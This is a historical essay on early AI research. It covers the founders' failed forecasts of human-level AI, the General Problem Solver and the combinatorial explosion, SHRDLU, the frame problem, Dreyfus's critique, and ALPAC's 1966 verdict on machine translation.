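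- A computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem.
- A computer would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value.
- Most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs, or of qualitative statements about them.

Each prediction extended something a program could already do. *1957 When Machines That Think, Learn, and Create Arrived* (Conversable Economist, 2020) quotes Simon's evidence. Several computers could play rudimentary chess. The Logic Theorist was finding proofs, and its makers were also using it to predict how people solve problems. The ILLIAC computer at the University of Illinois was composing music that "a competent judge" had told Simon was aesthetically interesting. Simon warned his audience, however, that successful programs of this kind were "still very few".

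Simon went on to say that there were now machines "that think, that learn, and that create", and that in a "visible future" the range of problems they could handle would be "coextensive with the range to which the human mind has been applied". This is a prediction of human-level AI, or close to one, but it has no date. People who say that he promised human-level AI by 1967 are mistakenly applying the ten-year deadline he gave for four other predictions.

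Simon's argument depended on a distinction between well-structured and ill-structured problems. A problem is ill-structured if it is about words or symbols rather than numbers, if its goal is vague, or if there is no known and practicable method for solving it. Simon thought that most of an executive's important decisions were ill-structured, and gave the example of drafting a sick-leave policy. He claimed that researchers had begun to learn how to program computers to solve ill-structured problems.

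The Logic Theorist dealt with symbols and had to search because it had no systematic method. But its goal was clear, since a proof is either valid or not, and there is no such test for a sick-leave policy. Minsky was more careful, and pointed out that most of the experimental work concerned problems for which a program could tell whether a proposed solution was acceptable. A chess program's success is therefore weak evidence that a program could draft policies, even though Simon's definition puts both problems in the same class.

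Simon's most quoted prediction is that machines would be capable within twenty years "of doing any work that a man can do". Writers usually date it to 1965, when it appeared in a book of his essays, but he first published it in 1960, so the deadline was 1980 rather than 1985. He wrote the 1960 essay for an anniversary volume for his business school, whose editors had asked whether machines would manage the corporation of 1985.

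Simon expected that people would still have jobs in 1985 because of comparative advantage. Suppose that in an hour a machine can do ten times as much bookkeeping as a person and twice as much gardening. As long as machines are scarce, it makes sense to use them for bookkeeping and leave the gardening to people, even though the machines are better at both. Simon thought people would keep their greatest advantage in work on rough ground, such as driving earth-moving equipment, in some kinds of problem solving, and in services where customers want to deal with someone face to face. Langlois (2002), in *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work*, found that these forecasts had held up remarkably well, unlike Simon's better-known ones about AI.

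Muehlhauser thinks this passage makes it unclear whether Simon was predicting human-level AI. The passage does show that he was not predicting mass unemployment. But comparative advantage depends on relative costs, so it applies even when one party is better at everything. Simon distinguished what machines would be able to do "technologically" from what people would do "economically". He still predicted that machines would be technologically capable of any human work by 1980, and he was wrong.

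### Good's lizard

I. J. Good, a mathematician who had worked at Bletchley Park, Britain's wartime codebreaking centre, made bolder predictions than Simon but hedged them more carefully. In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, an IBM research lecture of June 1959, he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take twenty years, "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", which meant it would arrive between about 1972 and 1989. The guess applied only if somebody built the machine within a hundred years, which Good thought more likely than not. He predicted that people could then set the machine to design a better one, and that an "explosion" would follow in which machines took over all the problems of science and technology.

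By 1962 Good was arguing that most of the difficulty lay in reaching the intelligence of a small lizard, because a human baby is the product of billions of years of evolution, only about a million of which passed in human form. He thought that spending many times more would probably get from the lizard to a baby, and that a small further percentage would get to the baby Newton. People could then educate the machine and ask it to design its successor. Good guessed that all this would happen in 1978, at a cost of between about $50 million and $5 billion.

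Good described a lizard as "totally unable to play draughts", and he saw that what animals do without thinking might be harder to build than skill at a board game. He still arrived at 1978, so the mistake about chess can't explain all of the early optimism. Good had an idea of how the difficulty was distributed between lizard, baby and Newton, but he couldn't measure the total. Evolution's timetable doesn't help, since nobody knows how to convert a million years of natural selection into years of engineering.

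Good's later dates were more cautious. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he defined such a machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build one in the twentieth century. In 1970 he estimated that it would happen in 1994, give or take ten years.

### What Minsky said, and what *Life* printed

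In 1961 Minsky, then 33, said that machines "may surpass us in general intelligence" within our lifetime, and that he believed Simon and his colleagues agreed. In a survey of the field from about the same time, he wrote that we are on the threshold of an era that intelligent problem-solving machines will strongly influence and "quite possibly" dominate, but he gave no date and declined to guess about the future. By 1967 he was "convinced" that within a generation "few compartments of intellect will remain outside the machine's realm", and that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved". If a generation is 25 or 30 years, he meant by 1992 or 1997.

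In November 1970, *Life* magazine published a more extreme prediction attributed to Minsky, in an article by Brad Darrach about Shakey, a robot at the Stanford Research Institute. Darrach quoted Minsky as saying that in three to eight years there would be "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being", able to read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics. The machine would then begin to educate itself and within a few months would be a genius. Darrach reported that other researchers thought this a little wishful and said they would need fifteen years.

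Two historians of AI, McCorduck and Daniel Crevier, report that Minsky wrote a denial of the quotation at the time, and in an interview published in 1997 he called it "made up". Bert Raphael, who had worked on Shakey and spent a lot of time with Darrach, said that many of the article's direct quotations were imaginary or completely out of context. He also said that Darrach described seeing Shakey hurry from office to office, although the group was changing computers during the visit and never demonstrated anything.

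Muehlhauser, who collected this evidence, also points out easily checked mistakes in Darrach's article. Darrach misspelt Shakey's name throughout and called Alan Turing "Ronald". He wrote that Shakey could travel about the Moon for months without instructions from Earth, but according to Crevier it could barely get down a straight corridor.

None of this proves that Darrach invented the prediction. Even a careless reporter can quote someone correctly, and Muehlhauser did not find a copy of Minsky's rebuttal. In the 1997 interview, Minsky said that he had really shared McCarthy's view that an intelligent system would take between four and four hundred years. Muehlhauser could not find McCarthy saying anything like this before 1977. But in a letter from Stanford University dated 21 April 1972, McCarthy told Michie that the goal might take five hundred years or only five, because some fundamental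 discoveries had yet to be made. McCarthy was therefore making a version of the joke within a year and a half of the *Life* article, which makes Minsky's account somewhat more believable, though the letter is not direct evidence of what Minsky thought. The sentence from 1967 is a safer example of Minsky's optimism, because he undoubtedly wrote it.

### Michie's survey and the sceptics

Some well-informed people were never persuaded. At the 1961 panel discussion, John Pierce, a research director at Bell Laboratories, lectured on the limits of existing programs. McCarthy told him his picture was "almost completely false" because he was judging by the computers of the day. Pierce answered that he was "not at all converted". When Minsky offered to bet that the IBM 704 could eventually read handwriting faster than a person, Pierce asked how long they would have to wait, and whether he would live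 that long. Shannon, who had signed the Dartmouth proposal, wrote in 1963 that the problem of machines becoming smarter than people was "a long way in the future" and might never arise.

The best evidence about ordinary researchers comes from a questionnaire that Michie took to a small conference on the social implications of machine intelligence, held on Lake Como in June 1972. Powell (2023), in *The ‘artificial intelligentsia’ and its discontents*, found it in the archives. Michie gave participants one copy for the first day and another for the last, and asked them to place various achievements on a scale from five to fifty years. He then gave the same survey to 67 British and American computer scientists who worked in or near the field, and published the results in *Nature*.

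They answered as follows about computing systems with the intelligence of an adult human:

| Expected time from 1972 | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| 20 years or less | 27% |
| 20 to 50 years | 32% |
| More than 50 years | 42% |

(The shares add up to 101% because of rounding.) Someone who agreed with Minsky's 1967 prediction would have answered twenty years or a little more. Nearly three quarters of respondents expected it to take longer than twenty years, and the largest group expected more than fifty. Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, points out that the median answer was fifty years, longer than in almost all later surveys, where it was usually thirty to forty. On this evidence, the computer scientists of 1972 were, if anything, more cautious than their successors.

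The survey seems to have offered only five possible answers, so, as Grace notes, people whose real estimate was thirty-five years may have rounded up to fifty. Nobody asked the respondents how confident they were. AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* also remarks that Michie published very little about his method. And 1972 was sixteen years after Dartmouth, long enough for people to have changed their minds, so we can't infer from the answers what the same people would have said in 1957.

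Some seem to have changed their minds. Good had moved his date from 1978 to about 1994. According to the National Academy of Sciences' *Biographical Memoirs* (1997), Newell worked more and more on the limitations and inflexibilities of his early programs, including the Logic Theorist and its more ambitious successor, the General Problem Solver. *Forecasting and assessing the impact of artificial intelligence on society* (Firschein, Fischler and colleagues, 1973) began by stating that machines were "still remote" from a level of intelligence comparable to human thought.

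### Later studies of the old forecasts

In *How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analysed 95 dated predictions of human-level AI, made from 1950 onwards. More than a third of the forecasters expected it fifteen to twenty-five years after they wrote, which seems to confirm the old joke that AI is always twenty years away. Experts' predictions were much like those of non-experts, and current predictions much like earlier ones that had failed.

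How much this result shows about the founders depends on whose forecasts the collection includes. Muehlhauser sorted a later version, with 65 forecasts by individuals. Only five came from the earliest AI scientists, while 18 came from a close-knit group of futurists who met on mailing lists in the 1990s and 23 from a single series of interviews in 2011 and 2012. Contractors working with MIRI had assembled the original collection, and one of MIRI's founders belonged to the 1990s group, so the contractors may have gathered the predictions that were easiest for them to find. Armstrong and Sotala's result may well be right about the people they counted. But five forecasts are far too few to show what AI researchers in general believed in the 1960s, and Michie's survey, with more than ten times as many respondents, found something different.

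The individual predictions are also biased toward optimism, and finding more of them would not correct this. Most early AI papers contain no forecast, and researchers who expected slow progress had less reason to write one. Grace likewise notes that public statements tend to be more optimistic than survey answers.

Muehlhauser concludes that the hype was real and peaked between 1956 and 1973, but that later writers often exaggerate it. The written record supports both claims. Simon, Good and Minsky, who were among the most prominent people in the field, did make predictions that failed badly. But the most extravagant quotation is doubtful, the most famous one is usually misdated, and many of their colleagues expected a much longer wait.

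Muehlhauser also tried to guess how he would have judged the matter at the time. If he had studied it for fewer than fifteen hours, mostly by talking to optimists such as Simon and Minsky, he might well have believed them. With more than forty hours, he would probably have ended up closer to Shannon and Pierce, especially after 1965, when the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus published a detailed critique of the field. He admits that it is hard to be sure of this in hindsight. Long-range forecasting had more prestige in the 1960s than it does now, and the best-known study of how badly experts do it, by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, did not appear until 2005.

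## Why did general problem solvers fail to scale?

In 1957 Newell, Shaw and Simon began work on the General Problem Solver (GPS), a program meant to solve many kinds of problem with one method. It could solve a fair variety of small puzzles, but neither GPS nor its successors grew into a machine that could do every intellectual task. There were two main obstacles. First, the number of possible sequences of steps grows so fast with their length that a program needs detailed knowledge of a problem to find a good one, and GPS was general because it used very little such knowledge. Second, real problems, unlike puzzles, rarely come with a complete list of what is relevant.

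### States, operators and differences

The Logic Theorist's methods worked only in logic. GPS separated its problem-solving method from the description of the task, so people could give it a new task without rewriting the method. Newell and Simon took the method from people, as Laird and Rosenbloom recount in *In Pursuit of Mind* (1992). They had people think aloud while working on logic problems, then went through the transcripts. People often chose a step because it would narrow the gap between their current position and their goal, which Newell and Simon called means-ends analysis.

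A state is a description of the situation at one moment. An operator is an action that turns one state into another, and it may have conditions. A difference is a respect in which the present state falls short of the goal, and a table lists which operators help with which differences. GPS then goes through a loop:

1. Compare the present state with the goal, and stop if they match.
2. Pick the most important difference.
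3. Find an operator in the table that reduces it.
4. If the operator's conditions hold, apply it and go back to step 1.
5. If they don't, make it a subgoal to bring them about, and use the same procedure on the subgoal first.

Laird and Rosenbloom's example is a traveller in Pittsburgh who wants to be in Menlo Park, California. The main difference is a distance of more than 2,000 miles, and the operator for reducing such a distance is a flight. The traveller can't board a plane from an office and has no ticket, so getting to the airport and buying a ticket become subgoals.

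The Tower of Hanoi shows how this procedure works. In a simple version of the puzzle, there are three pegs, A, B and C, and three discs, which start on A with the largest at the bottom and must end up on C. The player moves one disc at a time and may never put a disc on a smaller one. Suppose GPS ranks differences by disc size, so that a misplaced large disc matters most. It picks the operator "move the large disc to C", which it can't apply until both smaller discs are on B. Within that subgoal, the medium disc matters most. But the small disc is on top of it, and B has to stay clear, so the small disc must go to C. GPS can make that move at once, and then make the moves that depended on it.

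| Move | What it achieves |
|---|---|
| 1. Small disc, A to C | Frees the medium disc and leaves B clear for it |
| 2. Medium disc, A to B | Gets it off the large disc |
| 3. Small disc, C to B | Clears C for the large disc |
| 4. Large disc, A to C | Removes the most important difference |
| 5. Small disc, B to A | Frees the medium disc and leaves C clear for it |
| 6. Medium disc, B to C | Removes the next difference |
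| 7. Small disc, A to C | Removes the last one |

GPS finds the seven-move solution, the shortest possible, without trying a wrong move. But its success depends largely on the ranking, which a person supplied. If the small disc came first, GPS would move it to C immediately and could then get no other disc there without undoing the result it had ranked highest.

### Eleven tasks and what people had to supply

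In *GPS*, Ernst and Newell (1969) tried the General Problem Solver on eleven kinds of task. They wanted to find out how general the program was, so most of the tasks were easy. For each one, somebody had to decide what a state should record and which operators to include.

| Task | A state records | Operators |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Which peg each disc is on | Move a disc |
| Missionaries and cannibals | Who is on each river bank, and where the boat is | Ferry one or two people |
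| Father and two sons | The same | Ferry people up to the boat's weight limit |
| Monkey and bananas | Where the monkey and the box are | Walk, push the box, climb, grasp |
| Water jugs | How much is in each jug | Fill, empty, pour |
| Three coins | Which sides are up, and how many turns remain | Turn over two coins |
| Bridges of Königsberg | Where the walker is, and which bridges he has crossed | Cross a bridge |
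| Letter series | A partly worked-out pattern | Propose "same letter" or "next letter" |
| Parsing a sentence | Words and phrases | Rules of grammar |
| Proving theorems | Logical formulas | Rules of inference |
| Integration | Mathematical expressions | Standard integrals and ways of rewriting |

GPS could solve simple problems of these kinds, except for the bridges. The walk has to cross each of the seven bridges exactly once, and Leonhard Euler proved in 1736 that this is impossible. A program that only searches for such a walk can at best try every route without finding one.

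Simon (1973), in *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems*, lists five things that people had to give GPS before it could start: a description of the solution or a test for it, terms for describing states, operators with their conditions, differences with tests for detecting them, and the table that connects differences to operators. These are fairly easy to provide for a puzzle, because its author has already left out irrelevant details such as the colour of the discs. The trip to Menlo Park is harder to describe, because somebody must decide that money and tickets belong in the description and that the traveller's shoes don't. Laird and Rosenbloom count GPS's reliance on a programmer for such decisions among its weaknesses.

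One charge was that the people who prepared the problem did the real thinking. Simon quoted a reply that he and Newell had given. If the charge were true, a person who faced several similar tasks in a row would find only the first one a problem, since the preparation would already be done, and that isn't what happens. The reply shows that some work remains after the preparation, but not how much. Simon conceded that much of the effort goes into giving problems structure and "only a fraction of it" into solving them afterwards. He even said that the world presents hardly any well-structured problems. An architect designing a house, for example, has no exact test for a good one and can't list all the possible shapes and materials (Simon's own list includes Vermont marble, camel's hides and ice).

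Simon nevertheless saw no reason to think that such problems needed a new kind of problem solver. He and John Hayes later built UNDERSTAND, a program that read the written instructions for a puzzle and worked out the states and operators from them. One of its puzzles described a tea ceremony but had the same structure as the Tower of Hanoi. This was progress, but the person who wrote the instructions had already left out everything irrelevant.

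### The combinatorial explosion

A problem that takes twenty steps, with ten choices at each step, has 10^20 possible paths. A computer that checks a million paths a second would need about three million years to check them all. Researchers call this growth in the number of paths the combinatorial explosion. The British mathematician James Lighthill made it one of his main criticisms of AI research in a 1973 report to a funding council.

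Now suppose that the program knows enough about the problem to rule out some of the choices at every step.

| Choices left at each of 20 steps | Number of paths | Time at a million paths a second |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100,000,000,000,000,000,000 | About three million years |
| 5 | About 95,000,000,000,000 | About three years |
| 3 | About 3,500,000,000 | About an hour |
| 2 | About 1,000,000 | About a second |

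In a twenty-step search, halving the choices at each step from ten to five helps about as much as making the computer a million times faster. Without that reduction, a computer a million times faster can look only six steps further ahead in the same time. Knowledge that rules out choices is worth more than speed because it shrinks the search again at every step, while a faster computer divides the total time only once.

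In 1960, Minsky put the number of move choices in the whole game of chess at about 10^120 and remarked that the search would take impossibly long even if every particle in the galaxy were part of one parallel computer. Faster hardware alone could not solve such problems, so a program had to use prior knowledge and information gathered during the search to decide what to try next.

General theorem provers also failed to scale. In 1965 the logician Alan Robinson published a rule of inference called resolution, which lets a computer do all its logical reasoning in one uniform way. Newell (1983), in *Intellectual Issues in the History of Artificial Intelligence*, recalls that for a time it seemed that a theorem prover of this type would be the core of any general AI system, and researchers applied the technique to answering questions, planning a robot's actions and writing programs. A user could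 add any fact to the database as a logical statement, but the prover handled all statements alike, whatever they meant, and the user had no way to tell it how to approach a problem. Each new fact added more possible inferences, nearly all of them useless. Within a few years it was clear that these programs could do only trivial tasks, and they seemed no closer to doing real mathematics.

### The price of generality

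A well-known recipe solves the Tower of Hanoi by alternating between two moves. The first shifts the smallest disc one peg along in a fixed direction, which depends on whether the number of discs is odd or even, and the second is the only legal move that leaves that disc alone. The recipe requires no search and works for any number of discs, but it is useless for anything else. At the other extreme, a method called generate and test produces possible answers and checks each one. It applies to every problem for which a check exists, but on most it is hopelessly slow.

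Newell concluded from such cases in 1969 that a method requiring little information about a problem will apply to many problems but do little for each. He called these weak methods. Means-ends analysis is a weak method, although it requires more information than generate and test, in the form of a table of differences, and shortens the search as a result. Hill-climbing, another weak method, makes small changes and keeps those that improve the result, so it requires only a way to tell better from worse. Minsky had already pointed out that it can stop at a minor peak. He thought the more basic trouble on really difficult problems was finding any significant peak, because most small changes make no difference to the result and so give the program no indication of which direction to take.

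The trade-off between generality and power fits the evidence of the time. When the logician Hao Wang wrote a theorem prover that used known results in mathematical logic, it did much better than the Logic Theorist. Newell reports that the AI researchers defended themselves by saying they wanted to find out how a human would prove such theorems. That is a good aim, but anyone who only wanted proofs now had a reason to prefer Wang's program. Still, the trade-off doesn't prove that no general method will ever be powerful, and people seem to be both general and fairly powerful.

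Some researchers concluded that intelligence lay in large amounts of specific knowledge, and by the mid-1970s they were announcing a change of paradigm. Expert systems, which apply hand-written rules taken from specialists, came partly out of this view. Newell doubted that the break was so sharp, because the knowledge-rich programs still used search except where the problems were very easy relative to the knowledge in the programs. He distinguished two kinds of search that an intelligent system has to do. The search for a solution grows explosively, but the search of the program's memory for something relevant need not, because people can arrange the memory in advance for quick retrieval.

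The psychologist Ohlsson (2012) argues in *The Problems with Problem Solving* that Newell and Simon's search for general problem-solving strategies failed. He still considers heuristic search the centrepiece of what psychologists know about how people tackle unfamiliar problems, but he finds the theory seriously incomplete because it doesn't explain where people get the states, operators and strategies that programmers supplied for GPS.

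### Soar

Newell kept pursuing generality. In 1982, he, John Laird and Paul Rosenbloom began developing Soar, a program meant to provide the fixed machinery for any kind of thinking. Laird, Newell and Rosenbloom (1986) wrote that the ultimate goal was a system that could perform "the full range of cognitive tasks", use every problem-solving method suited to them, and learn about all aspects of its work.

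Soar keeps its long-term knowledge as if-then rules. At each step, the rules whose conditions hold propose operators or express preferences among them. If these preferences single out one operator, Soar applies it. Otherwise, it reaches an "impasse" and automatically sets up a subgoal of resolving it, for instance by trying out the rival operators in its memory and comparing the results. It then stores the outcome as a new rule so that the same impasse won't arise again. The first time Soar plays the Tower of Hanoi, it may have to look ahead to find out whether the small disc should go to B or to C, but after that it can use the stored rule.

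Soar addresses this trade-off by falling back on weak methods when it has little knowledge and acting directly when it has a lot, and practice can move it from one condition to the other. But supplying that knowledge was difficult. Newell had led an earlier project at Carnegie Mellon to build up large sets of rules purely by instruction, much as one teaches a person. None of the project's programs could take general instructions, and none grew to a reasonable size. Newell called it "a first-class failure". When a version of Soar flew simulated military aircraft in the late 1990s, it relied on more than 5,000 rules, most of which people had written for the purpose. Milind Tambe, Newell and Rosenbloom also found in 1990 that learning sometimes slowed Soar down, because some of the rules it learned took too long to check against the situation.

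Like GPS, Soar could use the same machinery for very different tasks. But its power on any particular task came mostly from the knowledge people had put into it, and nobody found a way to put in enough for every task.

### SHRDLU's blocks

By the mid-1960s some researchers had a different complaint, that the early programs could prove theorems and play checkers but couldn't do the supposedly trivial things people call common sense. Newell dates a shift of interest to about 1965, when researchers began to study everyday reasoning in small artificial problems that would have seemed insignificant a few years earlier. In a typical problem, a monkey has to push a box under some bananas to reach them. Problems with children's blocks became so popular that people later spoke of "toy" tasks.

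The most impressive program of this kind was SHRDLU, which Terry Winograd finished at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 1970. SHRDLU conversed in typed English about a simulated table with coloured blocks, pyramids and a box, and it could move these objects with a simulated arm. When Winograd told it to find a block taller than the one it was holding and "put it into the box", SHRDLU worked out that "it" meant the taller block. When asked, it could also explain why it had moved something by tracing its subgoals back to the user's request.

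SHRDLU combined grammar, meaning and reasoning in one program, but its world of blocks was easy for reasons that don't apply elsewhere. SHRDLU had a complete and correct list of every object on the table, and nothing moved unless SHRDLU moved it. To pick something up meant only to lift it with the arm, whereas people also pick up children from school, illnesses and languages. The procedures that gave SHRDLU's words their meaning relied on these simplifications throughout. Extending the program to kitchens and then to the rest of life seemed possible at the time, but it would have required different procedures, not just more of them.

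Winograd came to think much the same. In a 1991 interview for the Charles Babbage Institute, he said that he had worked through the famous dialogue line by line. A question similar to one in the dialogue would probably have got an answer, he said, but nobody had tried to make SHRDLU usable by strangers because the pressure was to produce a demonstration. In *Understanding Computers and Cognition* (1986), written with Fernando Flores, he argued that a program of this type doesn't understand language at all and can only operate within the distinctions its programmer drew beforehand. His first judgement is hard to dispute, but the second depends on what one means by understanding, and Searle's critics would dispute it.

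### The frame problem

John McCarthy hoped to give machines common sense by writing down everyday facts in mathematical logic. In 1969 he and Patrick Hayes described an obstacle to this plan. They had tried to prove formally that a person with a telephone could call someone by looking up the number and dialing. The proof failed until they added the assumption that a person who has a telephone still has it after looking up a number.

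A human reader assumes that an action changes nothing beyond its stated effects. In logic this has to be made explicit, because a list of what an action changes leaves open whether it changed anything else. With 100 actions and 1,000 facts, one could need up to 100,000 statements that a given action leaves a given fact unchanged. The frame problem is how to avoid having to state everything that doesn't change.

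An obvious remedy is to assume that an action changes only what its description mentions. Planning programs of the 1970s did this, including STRIPS, which used means-ends analysis, as GPS had, to plan the actions of the robot Shakey. The assumption works well when the descriptions are complete, but actions can have any number of side effects. If someone moves a box, for example, the things inside it move too. McCarthy called this the ramification problem. He also described the qualification problem, which is that one can't list everything that has to be true for an action to succeed. His example was that air travel requires wearing clothes, which travel agents don't mention to their customers.

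People deal with such cases by jumping to conclusions and taking them back when they learn more. Ordinary logic doesn't allow this, since a new premise can never cancel an old conclusion. In the late 1970s McCarthy and others devised "nonmonotonic" logics in which it can. One idea was to prefer the account of events with the fewest abnormal changes. In 1986 Steve Hanks and Drew McDermott found a simple story for which this didn't work. Somebody loads a gun, waits for a while, and fires at a man. The natural conclusion is that he dies. But the logic equally allowed an account in which the gun mysteriously becomes unloaded during the wait and the man lives, because that account has no more abnormal changes than the first.

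Logicians later found ways to handle this story and many like it, so the narrow problem of describing what stays the same has good solutions. The wider problem was how a program should tell which of the thousands of things it knows are relevant to what it is doing. McCarthy had once hoped that a single simple theory of abnormality would solve all these problems, but he wrote that this "didn't work out when I tried it."

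### The barometer

In the late 1990s, McCarthy wrote in *From Here to Human-Level AI* that Newell and Simon had started on general intelligence with too narrow an idea of it. GPS treated problem solving as turning one expression into another by permitted steps, and somebody had to choose the expressions and steps first.

McCarthy called the circumstances in which the General Problem Solver worked a "bounded informatic situation", meaning that people have decided in advance which phenomena to consider. Scientists often work this way. An astronomer who calculates a comet's path from Newton's law of gravitation leaves out the push from the comet's escaping gas. If that push turns out to matter, a person has to make a new theory. In ordinary life, people are in what McCarthy called the "common sense informatic situation", where they know only some of the facts and no one has limited in advance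 which facts may be relevant.

His example is an examination question that asks how to find the height of a building with a barometer. The teacher wants the student to compare the air pressure at the top and at the bottom. But the student might instead:

- drop the barometer from the roof and time its fall;
- compare the length of its shadow with that of the building's;
- climb down the outside on a rope, using the barometer as a measuring rod;
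- lower it to the ground on a string and measure the string;
- offer it to the janitor in exchange for being told the height;
- ignore it, count the storeys and multiply by ten feet.

A program that marks these answers would need to know about shadows for the second, and for the fifth that janitors tend to know their buildings and might like a barometer. Even the first, which is proper physics, depends on knowing that buildings have roofs and that things can be dropped off them. One could write a program that handled all six, but another student might propose telephoning the architect, which could require knowledge the program lacked. McCarthy's point is that nobody can specify all the relevant knowledge before seeing the answers.

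McCarthy also thought that people can add to a problem without starting again, an ability he called elaboration tolerance. GPS could solve the puzzle of getting three missionaries and three cannibals across a river. A person told that only one of the cannibals can row, or that the river has an island, adjusts the plan, but a programmer had to revise GPS's description of the problem. He collected about 25 such variations on the puzzle.

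John McCarthy admitted that his own approach, logic, had not done much better, having had "limited success" with common sense. In 1959 he had proposed the Advice Taker, a program that people could improve by telling it things, including how to direct its search. Almost forty years later, he wrote that neither he nor anyone else had even started on letting people tell a program how to direct its search. He thought the gap between people and computers was largest in heuristics, and that computers' speed disguised it.

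In the same paper, McCarthy complained that slow progress and a demand to exploit what researchers had already found had led many of his colleagues to redefine AI "mistakenly". Sometimes the new definition ruled out human-level AI because it left people to decide what was relevant, which a human-level program would have to do itself. He was objecting to the redefinition, which is a separate matter from whether it is good engineering to build useful bounded systems that divide the work between people and machines. A field can work on bounded problems for years and still call the unbounded one its goal. If it stops doing so, the brittleness of its programs, their tendency to fail outside the cases that the designers foresaw, no longer looks like a defect that anyone has to fix.

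### Dreyfus and his critics

Hubert Dreyfus had argued in his 1965 report, *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, that this brittleness wasn't a passing difficulty. The RAND Corporation, a California research institute where Newell had once worked, had invited him to assess the field. He published a longer book, *What Computers Can't Do*, in 1972.

Dreyfus began by reviewing past work in game playing, translation, problem solving and pattern recognition. In each field he found quick success on simple cases, followed by much slower progress. Researchers took the early success as a first step towards human intelligence, which Dreyfus compared to saying that the first man to climb a tree had made progress towards reaching the Moon.

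Dreyfus's explanation was that people do things for which the programs had no equivalent. A chess master is at first only dimly aware of most of the board, and he counts out possible moves only after something about the position draws his attention to one area. People also see what is essential in a problem without trying everything, and they understand an ambiguous sentence because the situation makes one meaning stand out. Dreyfus denied that a list of facts and rules could replace these abilities. A rule applies only in certain contexts, and to recognise them a program would need further rules, which would have the same limitation. He argued that people escape this regress because they are already in a situation, with bodies, needs and skills, and don't have to assemble it from separate facts.

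AI researchers mostly reacted to Dreyfus's criticism with irritation, but some of their replies were good. Seymour Papert of MIT published a long rebuttal in 1968, in which he accused Dreyfus of misreading technical papers and of treating the weaknesses of particular programs as limits on all possible programs. Dreyfus had emphasized how poorly early chess programs played, and in 1967 a new MIT program, Mac Hack, beat him. He protested that he had only reported how well programs played at the time. That was strictly true, but readers could reasonably have expected the weakness to last.

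Turing answered a version of the main argument in 1950. He agreed that nobody can write down rules of conduct that tell a person what to do in every circumstance, but argued that laws of nature might still govern what the person does. If so, a machine might obey such laws too, even if nobody could state them as advice. McCarthy thought that people gave up on logic too easily, blaming logic as a whole when one particular set of concepts failed. He suggested that the pessimists try to prove a theorem about what logic couldn't express, but no one did. However, critics can argue that a project won't work in practice without proving that it is impossible.

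Newell took Dreyfus's central objection to be that the context of human action can't be broken down into separate elements. In 1983 he admitted that the replies "have simply not engaged this issue", and described it as a non-issue for AI. Calling it a non-issue was a little odd, since the frame problem and the barometer raise much the same issue from inside the field. McCarthy and Dreyfus agreed that nobody can say in advance what will be relevant, but disagreed about whether a suitable kind of logic could cope with that.

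Much of what Dreyfus wrote has held up well. Progress slowed after the early successes, and programs' lack of common sense was at least a large part of the reason. Attempts to write out everyday knowledge by hand, including the decades-long Cyc project, never produced a program with an ordinary person's common sense. He was also right that good chess players don't rely on examining vast numbers of moves.

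It was a mistake to infer that a machine must work the way people do. Deep Blue won at chess by examining about 200 million positions a second. Later systems that learned were closer to what Dreyfus had described. AlphaZero, which DeepMind announced in 2017, learned chess by playing against itself, and learned which moves deserve attention without being given rules for choosing them. It beat Stockfish, one of the strongest conventional programs, while examining roughly a thousandth as many positions per second. Large language models likewise use context to interpret ambiguous sentences, and can mark all the barometer answers sensibly, although no programmer gave them a list of facts about janitors.

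Dreyfus anticipated part of this. In the 1992 edition of his book, he accepted that neural networks, which learn from examples, escaped his objection to hand-written rules. He still doubted that they would generalise as people do unless they shared something of our bodies and needs. Language models have since acquired a great deal of everyday knowledge from text alone, without a body, which is strong evidence against his view. Yet the instructions that programmers write for such a model only specify how to adjust its numbers. They don't include the description of the everyday world that Dreyfus thought people would never manage to write.

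## Did funding bodies force the change of goal?

Funding cuts seem to explain only part of AI research's turn away from general intelligence, although a common history of the field treats them as the cause. The field depended on a handful of government agencies for its first few decades, and several of them cut its funding between 1966 and 1988. But many researchers had given up on general methods before they lost any money, and some of the cancelled programmes had never aimed at general intelligence. Still, American defence officials did push the leading laboratories towards military applications, and the cuts of the late 1980s made people wary of talking about AI at all.

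### ALPAC and machine translation

During the Cold War the US government wanted to read Soviet science quickly. The Department of Defense, the Central Intelligence Agency and the National Science Foundation (NSF) had funded machine translation research for about a decade when they asked the National Academy of Sciences for advice in October 1963. The Academy set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) under John Pierce of Bell Laboratories, the sceptic from the 1961 panel discussion. Hutchins (1996) reports in *ALPAC* that two other members were former machine translation researchers who had become disillusioned, and that a third, Alan Perlis, worked on AI.

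ALPAC, in *Language and Machines* (1966), distinguished two reasons for funding such research. It might be good science that was relevant to an agency's work, or it might soon save money or meet a need. The committee decided that the agencies had mostly funded it for the second reason, so it first asked whether they needed more translation, and found that they didn't. The government's Joint Publications Research Service had 4,000 translators under contract and used about 300 of them in an average month. The federal employment service in Washington had another 500 registered and no requests for a full-time translator. A scientist could also learn to read Russian papers in his own field in 200 hours or less.

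Machine translation was also poor value for money. ALPAC compared the cost of a US Air Force system, whose output human editors had to correct, with the cost of the alternatives.

| Who translated | Cost per 1,000 words |
|---|---|
| Air Force machine, with human editors | $36 (Russian words) |
| Air Force staff translators | $40 (Russian words) |
| Air Force contractors | $33 (Russian words) |
| Joint Publications Research Service | $16 (English words) |

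A Russian text usually gets longer in English because Russian has no articles. The real gap between the first and last prices was therefore somewhat smaller than it looks. But the Research Service was also faster, and experts preferred its translations.

The results were worse without the editors. In one test, people who read raw machine translations of physics papers had a comprehension level 29 percent lower than people who read human translations. In a list of plants, one program translated the Russian *luk* as "onion/bow" because the word can mean either. A person would know from the preceding words, "wheat, peas", that it meant onion. Another program translated the term for guinea pigs as "maritime piglets". ALPAC concluded that there had been no machine translation of general scientific text and that "none is in immediate prospect".

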